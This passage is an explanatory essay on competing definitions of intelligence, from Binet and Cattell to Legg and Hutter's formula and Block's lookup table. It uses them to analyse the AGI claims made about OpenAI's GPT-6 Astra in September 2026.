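# Definitions of intelligence as problem-solving or as learning from first principles, and how they decide claims about AI

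## Four things people mean by intelligence

Intelligence usually means a family of mental abilities that includes reasoning, learning, planning and solving problems. Psychologists have had a scale for measuring it since 1905, when Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published thirty short tests for Paris schoolchildren, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines that have it since the 1950s. Neither field has agreed on a definition. In 1921 fourteen educational psychologists tried to define the word in one journal, and Hines (1923), in *Measuring Intelligence*, found almost as many definitions as writers. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some seventy. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) weighs six serious candidates, including IQ scores, complex problem solving, learning efficiency and the ability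 to predict.

Two people can therefore agree on everything an AI system does and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because they define the word differently. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people already use a word, from a working definition, which sets a use for some purpose. The four definitions below are working definitions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose criteria both Wang and Chen borrow, held that we can ask whether such a definition is exact, useful, and close enough to the ordinary word, but that it makes little sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

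### Four students

Suppose a mathematics teacher tests four students in four ways. The students and their scores are imaginary.

The teacher first gives an ordinary exam of a hundred questions, and Ana answers 92 of them. She has had a private tutor for three years and worked through every past paper the school keeps. Under the *problem-solving definition*, intelligence is how well a system solves problems or reaches goals, regardless of how it gained the ability. By that standard, Ana is the most intelligent student in the room, and her preparation does not count against her.

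Next the teacher hands out one textbook chapter on a subject new to all four, and lets them study until each can state every rule in it. Ben takes a week, longer than anyone else. The teacher then sets twenty hard problems that require nothing outside the chapter, and Ben solves sixteen, the most of the four. Under the *knowledge-relative definition*, intelligence is how much a system can do with a given body of knowledge, compared with others who have the same knowledge. Ben ranks first under this definition because it doesn't count how long he took to learn the chapter.

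For the third test, the teacher invents a new kind of puzzle and shows each student worked examples one at a time until the student can reliably solve new puzzles of that kind. Chloe needs three examples. Under the *learning-efficiency definition*, intelligence is how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Prior knowledge is what the system has before it starts the task, whether built in or learned. Experience is the data, examples or trials it uses while learning the task. If Ana had also needed only three examples, Chloe might still rank higher, because Ana's years of tutoring gave her more prior knowledge.

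Finally, the teacher takes the books away, puts a pair of dice on each desk and asks for a general rule for the chance that two independent events both happen. After two weeks Dev, who has the lowest exam mark of the four, has worked out that you multiply the separate chances and can explain why. The other three have pages of results but haven't found the rule. Under the *first-principles definition*, intelligence is the ability to work out new knowledge from basic facts or observations without being taught it.

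| Student | Exam questions answered (of 100) | Problems solved from the shared chapter (of 20) | Worked examples needed for the new puzzle | Found the rule without a book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92 | 9 | 10 | No |
| Ben | 71 | 16 | 14 | No |
| Chloe | 64 | 11 | 3 | No |
| Dev | 58 | 10 | 12 | Yes |

The columns need not agree. A student can pick up patterns quickly but struggle to follow a long argument, or learn slowly from other people's examples but do well alone. Similarly, Ide noted in *Intelligence and Efficiency Tests Distinguished* that two students of very different ability can get the same score on an arithmetic test because one has had more or better training.

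In real people the abilities tend to go together, at least as far as tests can detect. Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) describes how people who do well in one intelligence test do roughly as well in the next, which led psychologists to suppose a "common factor" behind the scores. This evidence comes from short tests, so it has little bearing on anything like Dev's fortnight with the dice.

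### Early statements of the four ideas

Boring's article is also the source of the blunt definition of intelligence as "what the tests test". Boring called this a narrow definition, a starting point until observation allowed a wider one, though critics have often taken it for dogma. Lewis Terman, writing in the 1921 symposium *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, had already warned against defining intelligence solely by the tests of a given scale. Boring's definition belongs with the problem-solving family in that it counts a score regardless of what produced it. But Boring also compared intelligence to power in physics, the work a machine can do in a given time, and distinguished it from acquired skill. The US Army had found competent surgeons who did badly on its tests. On Boring's account, they had the knowledge and skill but had gained them late.

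AI researchers have also defined intelligence as problem-solving, but without the tests. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, defined it as the ability to solve hard problems. McCarthy (2007), another founder, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*. McCarthy doubted that people could learn much about machines from tests made for humans. The example was digit span, the number of digits a person can repeat after one hearing, which Ide had offered as a measure of capacity that training barely improves. Digit span correlates with other intellectual abilities in children, but the test is trivial for even a very limited computer.

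Herbert Woodrow, one of the fourteen psychologists of 1921, defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", as quoted by Hines. Of the early definitions, this is the closest to the learning-efficiency definition, because it concerns what a person can learn to do rather than what they can already do. However, it gives no way to compare how efficiently people learn. A student who acquires a capacity after three examples and one who needs three hundred both meet Woodrow's definition.

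Lightner Witmer, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is harder to classify. *Intelligence?* (Witmer, 1922) defines intelligence as "the ability to solve a new problem." This resembles the problem-solving definition, but it requires the problem to be new. Witmer's clinic used a board with eleven blocks to fit into it. About a quarter of three-year-olds passed, no more than half of four-year-olds, and practically all six-year-olds, so the board was a fair test of intelligence at four but did not test it at six. Witmer also wanted the examiner to record the time taken and the errors made before success, which is close to counting the trials a learner uses.

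An earlier article, Witmer's *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency* (1915), contains early versions of two further ideas. Witmer imagined two people who start out equally good at adding columns of figures and, after equal practice, reach equal speed and accuracy, though A has had the best instruction available and B has had none. Witmer judged B the more competent, because B improved by using intelligence, while A could rely on memory, imitation and a teacher's knowledge. Dev's case extends this idea from a skill to a piece of theory. The article also comes close to the knowledge-relative definition. A listener may fail to understand a difficult passage of psychology only because it is in Russian, or because they never studied psychology, so the examiner has to choose a passage that suits what the listener already knows. For the same reason, Witmer thought a college exam at the end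 of a year's course could show that students had retained information and methods, but not that their intelligence had grown.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

Psychology's best-known attempt to sort out these ideas is Raymond Cattell's 1943 distinction between fluid and crystallized ability. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) reproduces the original wording. Fluid ability is a general power to perceive relations between things, new or old. It rises until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consists of habits of judgment in a particular field, which fluid ability first built up but which no longer need fresh insight. An experienced accountant uses crystallized ability to spot a false entry at a glance, but needs fluid ability to work out what comes next in an unfamiliar sequence of shapes. Cattell held that tests at every age measure a mixture of the two, and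 that fluid ability dominates in childhood while crystallized ability underlies the best adult performances.

Brown's study of the letters between Cattell and the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb indicates that Cattell adopted and renamed Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B". Hebb had come to the problem through brain surgery. One patient, a 27-year-old man, had an IQ score of 83 before surgeons removed tissue from both frontal lobes to treat his epilepsy, and 94 afterwards. Hebb and the surgeon Wilder Penfield concluded that the standard tests could not detect the harm the operation had done. Hebb later argued that a person may need intellectual power to arrive at a better way of responding, but may then keep responding that way without that power.

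Crystallized ability resembles what the problem-solving definition counts as intelligence in familiar fields, and it accounts for much of Ana's exam mark. The match is only partial, because that definition gives equal credit for problems solved by fluid ability. Fluid ability is closer to the learning-efficiency definition. Cattell's "culture-free" test, for instance, gave its instructions through worked examples instead of words, much as the teacher did with Chloe's puzzle. Fluid ability also overlaps with the first-principles definition, since both involve seeing relations in new material. But a fluid-reasoning test is short and supplies everything the solver needs, so nobody has to build up a subject from observation to pass it.

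The knowledge-relative definition matches neither half of the pair. Its nearest counterpart is an equation that Cattell and colleagues wrote for a person's performance *P* on an intelligence test:

*P* = *G* + *dG* + *c* + *t* + *f* + *fv* + *e* + *K*

Here *G* is inborn general ability and *dG* is the part of general ability that environment has developed. The term *c* is how closely the person's culture and training match the test material, and *t* is familiarity with tests. The terms *f* and *fv* are temporary changes, *f* in the ability itself (through fatigue, for example) and *fv* in the will to use it. Finally, *e* is chance error and *K* is any special ability. Someone who compares two people by *P* alone is comparing all of these at once. Ben's teacher gave everyone the same chapter in an attempt to make *c* equal before interpreting any remaining difference.

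Skill and the ability to learn can differ much more in machines than in schoolchildren. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet 2019), which defends a version of the learning-efficiency definition, uses chess to explain why. No one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and the skill is good evidence of a wider ability to learn. A chess program's skill is not such evidence, because its programmers may have put it there. In Chollet's phrase, developers can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Someone who holds the problem-solving definition can accept all of this and reply that the program still wins. Chollet grants that performance on a task is the proper measure when that performance is all one wants from the system.

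### How language models work, and how people test them

Most current claims about machine intelligence concern language models, programs that take in text and produce more text. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers begin with weights set more or less at random. Training software then feeds the model passages from a huge collection of text, and at each point the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A common measure of the error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The error is about 0.7 if *p* is one half and 4.6 if it is one in a hundred. The software then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process over the whole collection. The largest training runs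 probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Predicting text well requires a good deal of knowledge of grammar, facts and methods, and the weights come to encode much of it. They do not store each fact in a separate place, though a model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of answers, or problems whose solutions a computer can check. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent improvement depends increasingly on this stage. Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Text that a user supplies, such as Chloe's three worked examples, can change what the model does within that conversation, but the change does not carry over to the next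 conversation unless other software stores it.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before its final answer. It may try one approach, check a step, abandon the approach and compare the result of another. Its weights don't change during this process, but it uses more computation on the question, so the same model can do better or worse depending on how much reasoning its operator allows.

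Researchers use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming jobs or games, with a scoring rule. Chollet says benchmarks are attractive because anyone can repeat the test, every system faces the same one, and running it again costs little. During the test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what input the model receives, what information it keeps from earlier steps, and which tools it can use, such as a calculator or a web search. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together, just as a student's score on the same exam depends partly on whether notes and a calculator are allowed.

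Contamination is the presence of test answers, or close copies of test tasks, in a model's training data. The problem predates computers. Witmer wrote in 1922 that if everyone in a group passes a supposed intelligence test, either the test is too easy or some of them already knew how to solve it. Ide described a milder form of the problem in the Courtis arithmetic tests, whose author also published practice cards for them. Schools drilled their pupils and sent in the results, which raised the national standard against which other schools judged themselves. Those pupils could add faster, but a model that was trained on the answer to one question may be unable to solve another of the same kind.

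Testing a model on tasks written after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, partly guards against memorized answers. The model may still have trained on an older problem that differs only in its numbers, and if it can search the web during the test, it can look up an answer published after the cutoff.

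## Finding out which definition a claim uses

People rarely define intelligence when they say that an AI system has it or lacks it. Four questions usually reveal which definition they are using. Suppose a newspaper reports that a new program is smarter than a lawyer.

1. *What does the claim become without the word?* Cross out "smarter" and write down what the program does. The reporter may mean that it scored above the average candidate in the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise.
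2. *What result would refute it?* A poor score on a newly written bar exam would count against that claim, but a lost court case would not. If nobody can name a result that would count against a claim, no result can support it either.
3. *Does it matter how the program gained the ability?* Imagine telling the reporter that the developers trained it on every past exam. Someone who answers that it still passed is using the problem-solving definition.
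4. *Who is the comparison with?* The program may beat a nervous graduate and lose to a partner with thirty years' practice and a library.

Some people will withdraw the claim at the third question, and their reason shows which of the other definitions they hold. If they object that the program had read far more law than any candidate, they want to compare systems that have the same knowledge. If they object that it needed thousands of practice questions, they care about learning efficiency. If they object that it only repeated arguments lawyers had already written, they want something closer to first principles.

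Replacing "smarter" with "understands" or "thinks" does little to show which definition a claim uses. Wang warns against defining intelligence through words such as "thinking", "mind" or "consciousness", because each is about as hard to define as intelligence itself.

### When the disagreement is only about the word

Two teachers who have seen the four students' results might disagree about whether Ana or Chloe is more intelligent. *Verbal Disputes* (2011), by the philosopher David Chalmers, gives a test for whether a dispute is merely verbal, meaning that it arises wholly because the two sides mean different things by some word. The two sides stop using the word and check whether they still disagree about anything that was part of the dispute. Both teachers accept that Ana answered 92 questions and that Chloe needed only three examples. If they can find nothing else to disagree about without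 using the word "intelligent", their dispute was merely verbal.

Suppose, though, that one teacher expects Chloe to overtake Ana within a term in a subject new to both, and the other does not. They would still disagree if they stopped using the word "intelligent", but a term of lessons could settle the question. If the school has one scholarship, they may also disagree about whether it should reward what a student can already do or how fast she learns, and another exam wouldn't settle that.

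The test is inconclusive when people run out of other words. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several competing definitions. Agüera y Arcas says some people who use the term are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Someone who gives up the word "conscious" may have no other way to say what they mean, and Chalmers allows that their dispute could still be real.

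Chen describes how Rudolf Carnap found a similar confusion in the study of probability. Writers were attacking each other's definitions, so Carnap asked what each of them was trying to define. Some turned out to mean how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis, as a detective does when calling a suspect's guilt probable. Others meant how often something happens in the long run, as a casino owner does when working out the odds at roulette. Carnap gave the two concepts separate names and held that no broader concept covered both.

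### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that people might later date the arrival of AGI to "about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he let users decide whether Astra met the definition.

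Brockman made several claims that need separate tests. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Brockman's account of Astra filling out forms and moving through spreadsheets, "often at superhuman speed". That is a claim about problem-solving, and a timed comparison with office workers could refute it. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing". Brockman said the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself. This is closer to the learning-efficiency definition, though Brockman did not say how much teaching the system could receive before it adapted.

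Brockman also predicted that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This prediction is about what people will agree to call AGI, so a survey could refute it, but no test of Astra could.

OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Information Age, describes AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a problem-solving definition restricted to work with economic value. A system that keeps books better than people do would meet the standard for bookkeeping, regardless of how it learned.

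It is hard to decide what "most economically valuable work" covers. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as valuable depends on wages, labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. "Most" could also mean something different depending on whether one counts occupations, hours or wages. Economic value also shifts, since a job that software does for almost nothing soon makes up less of the total. OpenAI published little that would settle whether Astra meets the definition. EconoTimes (2026) notes that the company reported no result on GDPval, its own benchmark for comparing models' work with that of professionals in dozens of occupations.

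Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite than Brockman. He wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived," but gave no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had supplied the chips that trained Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. An incentive is a good reason to want evidence, but it does not make the claim false. The larger problem is that Huang's claim fails at the first question, because removing "AGI" leaves only "has arrived."

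Huang's definition was clearer in March. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reports that Huang said AGI had already been achieved. Huang was responding to the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had proposed testing for AGI by whether an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars. That is a problem-solving claim, and anyone could check whether such a company exists. But if AGI existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang meant something different by the word.

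Other people answered the question with their own definitions. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models, as he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay. Predicting text takes so much knowledge that training on this one narrow-looking task produces abilities nobody directly trained. Musser objects that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so in humans these abilities are separate from language. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning.

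Agüera y Arcas treats breadth and level of performance as separate. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. His problem-solving definition therefore requires a wide range of tasks but hardly any standard of performance.

Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, denies that today's models are general intelligences because they learn too inefficiently. He says a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would still learn and reason much better. This standard is higher than human level, so a machine that learned exactly as much as a person from the same books would not meet it.

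Ben Goertzel, who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, found that Astra did only what he could do unaided, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. His complaint about creativity is closest to the first-principles definition. His remark about speed shows why the fourth question matters, because he was comparing Astra with himself, an AI researcher with some thirty years' experience, and most people would also fall short of that standard.

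Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust its abilities were. Marcus expected it to do best where someone can verify the answer, and to have "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, similarly object that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Flexibility in the real world is also a problem-solving standard, but a more demanding one than Agüera y Arcas's. Marcus also wanted to know how Astra works inside, mainly to judge what it can and cannot do.

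Much of this disagreement would disappear if everyone stopped using the word "AGI". Agüera y Arcas can accept that a language model is trained on far more text than any person reads, and Bach can accept that people use one for tasks its developers never planned. They disagree about which of these facts matters when deciding whether to call a model AGI. Brockman and Marcus would still disagree without the word. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was already changing how people work at OpenAI and would help a great many companies, while Marcus expected it to stumble often in open-ended work. A record of how often Astra finishes open-ended work without serious mistakes would show who was right.

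### Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The society, an association for researchers in the field, found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, test or threshold. It also found no generally accepted test they could have used. The proposed tests differ partly because they rest on different definitions of intelligence.

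| Test | What the system has to do | Nearest definition |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Converse in writing so that a judge cannot tell it from a person | Problem-solving |
| Nilsson Employment Test | Do the jobs that people are ordinarily paid to do | Problem-solving |
| Wozniak Coffee Test | Make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Problem-solving, in an unfamiliar place |
| Robot Student Test | Take university courses alongside human students and pass | Learning-efficiency, loosely |
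| ARC-AGI-3 | Discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar games | Learning-efficiency |
| Lovelace Test | Produce something its designers cannot explain from its design | First-principles, loosely |

None of these tests compares what two systems do with the same knowledge, so the knowledge-relative definition has no row of its own.

Astra's record on the society's list of tests was incomplete. For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the society relied on evidence about earlier GPT models. Astra itself scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Even someone who defines intelligence as problem-solving could judge Astra nearly perfect or rather poor, depending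 on which problems they count.

The society also separates Astra's achievements from those of OpenAI's other models. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and Astra then formalized and verified it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do. Someone who combines the best results of several systems may be describing a set of abilities that no single system has.

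The society's list includes the ten tasks from Marcus's 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Marcus suggested trying Astra on them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that this moves the goalposts. Marcus had helped to develop a definition of AGI that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, but several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, such as making a scientific discovery of Nobel Prize quality, which few well-educated adults do. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how Marcus uses the tasks. In the society's account of the bet, success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence that a system is general, but this doesn't imply that a system that fails them is not general.

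### Judging the definition itself

Once a reader has identified the definition, they can judge it by four criteria that Carnap proposed: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Wang and Chen both apply these criteria to definitions of intelligence.

Chen illustrates why a definition of a word should resemble its ordinary meaning by imagining intelligence defined as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. The definition would be exact and simple, but nobody means that by the word. The match need not be perfect, though. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept was more useful to them. Wang adds that a definition of intelligence must at least apply to an average human, must not depend on features only humans have, and must not be so broad that it includes a program for sorting lists.

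An exact definition leaves little room for interpretation. To compare people with machines, it must also use words that mean the same thing for both. Chen argues that "memory" does not, since an engineer can add more memory to a computer but nobody can add more to a person. Writing a definition as a formula doesn't guarantee that it is exact. Wang points out that mathematicians have fully specified the rules of probability, yet people still dispute how to apply them.

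A fruitful definition leads to general laws, predictions and measurements. Wang says it should also show AI researchers which features of the human mind a machine needs. Simplicity matters because a simpler concept is easier to use. The four criteria often conflict, and Wang concludes that the choice depends on a weighted sum of them, with each researcher setting the weights.

Chen judges six definitions in this way: IQ scores, complex problem solving, maximizing reward, adapting to an environment, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. Prediction comes out best because it explains a great deal and researchers can measure it, but it does not explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. A person might correctly forecast a storm and still go out without a coat. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions,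 and hopes that this will end the debate over how intelligent AI is. It probably won't if Wang is right about the weights, because an employer choosing software may care mostly about exactness, while a psychologist may insist that the definition stay close to ordinary usage.

By the same criteria, the definition in OpenAI's charter is simple, and an economist might find it fruitful because a system that met it would affect wages and employment. It is less similar to ordinary use, since most people would call a child's first sentences a sign of intelligence even though they have no economic value. The words "most" and "economically valuable" also make it inexact. OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans", is closer to everyday speech but even vaguer. Johnson asked Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools and memory they may use.

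### Proving one claim and concluding another

The main error in arguments about machine intelligence is proving a claim under one definition and then drawing the conclusion under another. Both enthusiasts and sceptics make this error.

Forrester, a consultancy, announced after the launch that AGI is here, using criteria it had published in August 2025. It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. But it judged Astra by the criteria for the first of four stages. Software at that stage acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision. It also carries out related tasks over several days, detects gaps in its own knowledge, and improves its actions by using memory and evaluating its own output. Forrester acknowledges that Astra barely passes on self-learning,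 because what it learns disappears at the end of the run. The evidence therefore supports a claim about a closely supervised system working in one domain, although a reader who looks up Forrester's definition of AGI will expect an autonomous system that works across many.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, made a similar mistake from the sceptical side. He told Information Age that it would be amazing if Astra had matched "all human cognitive capabilities", and was sure that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He may well be right, and one such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but neither of OpenAI's definitions requires that. A system could fail at a child's puzzle and still outperform people at most paid work. To show that Astra falls short of the charter's definition,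 Walsh would need to find failures in that work, such as accounts that do not balance or contracts that leave out a clause the client asked for.

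## Judging a claim about problem-solving

A claim that one system solves problems better than another leaves open which problems count and how much each of them counts. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) contains the best-known attempt to settle both with a formula. Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions and noticed that nearly all of them describe someone pursuing a goal in surroundings they do not fully know. They summed this up as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into mathematics:

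Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*

The agent *π* is the system under test, formally a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment *μ* responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a few rounds and changes the guess.

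*V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1, because Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. *E* is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate.

*K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The environment's weight is 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. Environments need weights because there are infinitely many of them and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

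The sum Υ(*π*) is the agent's intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, would score very low because it earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. An agent with a high score must therefore be able to learn within an environment. But the formula does not measure how much the agent knew beforehand, so it belongs with the problem-solving definition.

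Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter present Υ as a definition and suggest that a practical test could approximate it by generating environments at random and weighting the scores by program length. They did not know how well a person would score. Much of the brain is specialized for input from the human senses, so people might not score far above some learning programs. No human score exists for checking a claim that a system is superhuman by this measure.

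### The choice of reference machine

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only three environments.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Agent A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.5, and agent B scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475, so A is more intelligent. Swapping the complexities of the first two environments lowers A's score to 0.225 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.325 and raises B's to 0.125 + 0.3 + 0.075 = 0.5. B is now more intelligent, though neither agent has changed.

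Such a swap is possible because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A programming language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in one line, while another needs several pages. Legg and Hutter measure complexity on a chosen reference machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program. Changing the machine alters each complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. Even so, a change of one bit was enough to reverse the ranking in the example.

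In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of reference machine can distort scores almost without limit on a measure Hutter himself had helped create. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment's program is so short that the environment dominates the sum that makes up the score. Any agent that breaks the rule then scores close to zero. If the rule is "do nothing", an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A similar construction reduces the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that is best on the original machine, almost to zero. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

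One can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that the choice of machine can change the ranking, but they expected little difference between simple machines when the agents are highly capable. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a rule for picking a natural one. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate to and from some trusted machine only moves the choice to the trusted machine. So the objection does not make every ranking arbitrary, but someone has to choose the weights and defend them.

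The same is true of an ordinary benchmark average, where the weights are the numbers of questions of each kind. If one system does at least as well as another on every task and better on some, no choice of weights puts it behind. No system can have this advantage over another across all computable environments, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does. But a system can have it on a limited list of tasks, such as twenty office jobs, which is a good reason to ask for the score on each job.

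### Block's lookup table

Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on what an agent does. Block argues instead, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block's 1981 argument rests on an imaginary machine. Its programmers list every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and keep those in which one side replies as a sensible person would. When a judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Imitation Game by looking up its replies, and Block concludes that it has no intelligence.

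The usual reply is that limits on time and memory rule the machine out. If the judge sends twenty messages and has only a thousand sensible choices each time, the table would have to cover 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, while the Earth contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real machine that talks this well must work out its replies by some method that covers many cases at once. Some writers have built such limits into the test or the definition. David Dowe proposed requiring a system that takes the Turing test to also have a compressed representation of its subject, and Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. Anyone who gives this reply concedes part of Block's point, though, because it makes at least one fact about the inside of the machine relevant.

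Legg and Hutter leave the limits out of their definition. In their view, a system that succeeds in a huge range of environments is intelligent, even if it uses a gigantic table. They argue that if the laws of physics already limit memory, the definition doesn't need to. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the machines built with it were not intelligent. We also wouldn't call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Leike and Hutter show that a table can score almost as high as the best agent under the formula. The table stores the best agent's moves for a long opening stretch, and the system acts arbitrarily afterwards, which barely changes the score if later rewards count for little.

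*Behaviorism and psychologism* answers Block differently, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a definition based on behaviour can exclude the machine after all.

The reply that a table of answers would need too much time and memory works only for a broad test. For a benchmark with a thousand fixed questions, the table needs only a thousand lines and would fit on a phone.

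### Can a frozen model be intelligent?

Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, rejects the objection that a model that gives correct answers still lacks intelligence if it has stopped learning. Ng defines intelligence as the ability to produce more examples of a concept after being given some. A system that sees drawings in a certain style is intelligent with respect to that style if judges cannot tell its drawings from the originals, beyond some small tolerance.

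According to Ng, a language model that reliably solves some kind of problem is still intelligent in that domain after its weights are fixed and all randomness is removed from its output. The model can no longer learn, but it still solves the problems. Learning would appear as a change in its results over time. By the same reasoning, a system that relies heavily on memory can be intelligent. Ng treats the efficiency of learning, which Chollet measures, as a separate dimension.

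The argument will not persuade someone who thinks "intelligence" means learning, since Ng's definition leaves learning out from the start. The example is also less clear than it looks, because a model with fixed weights and no randomness can still respond to what a user told it ten lines earlier, just as Legg and Hutter's agents choose an action based on everything that has happened so far. Ng's point holds best for a system that answers each question separately and retains nothing between questions. Such a system could do well in an exam but badly in the coin game, where the player has to notice the bias.

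### The mathematical results of 2026

An unsolved problem is an unusually good test of problem-solving because there is no answer to memorize. The most famous in mathematics was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It implies that the number of primes up to *x* stays within roughly √*x* of a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude.

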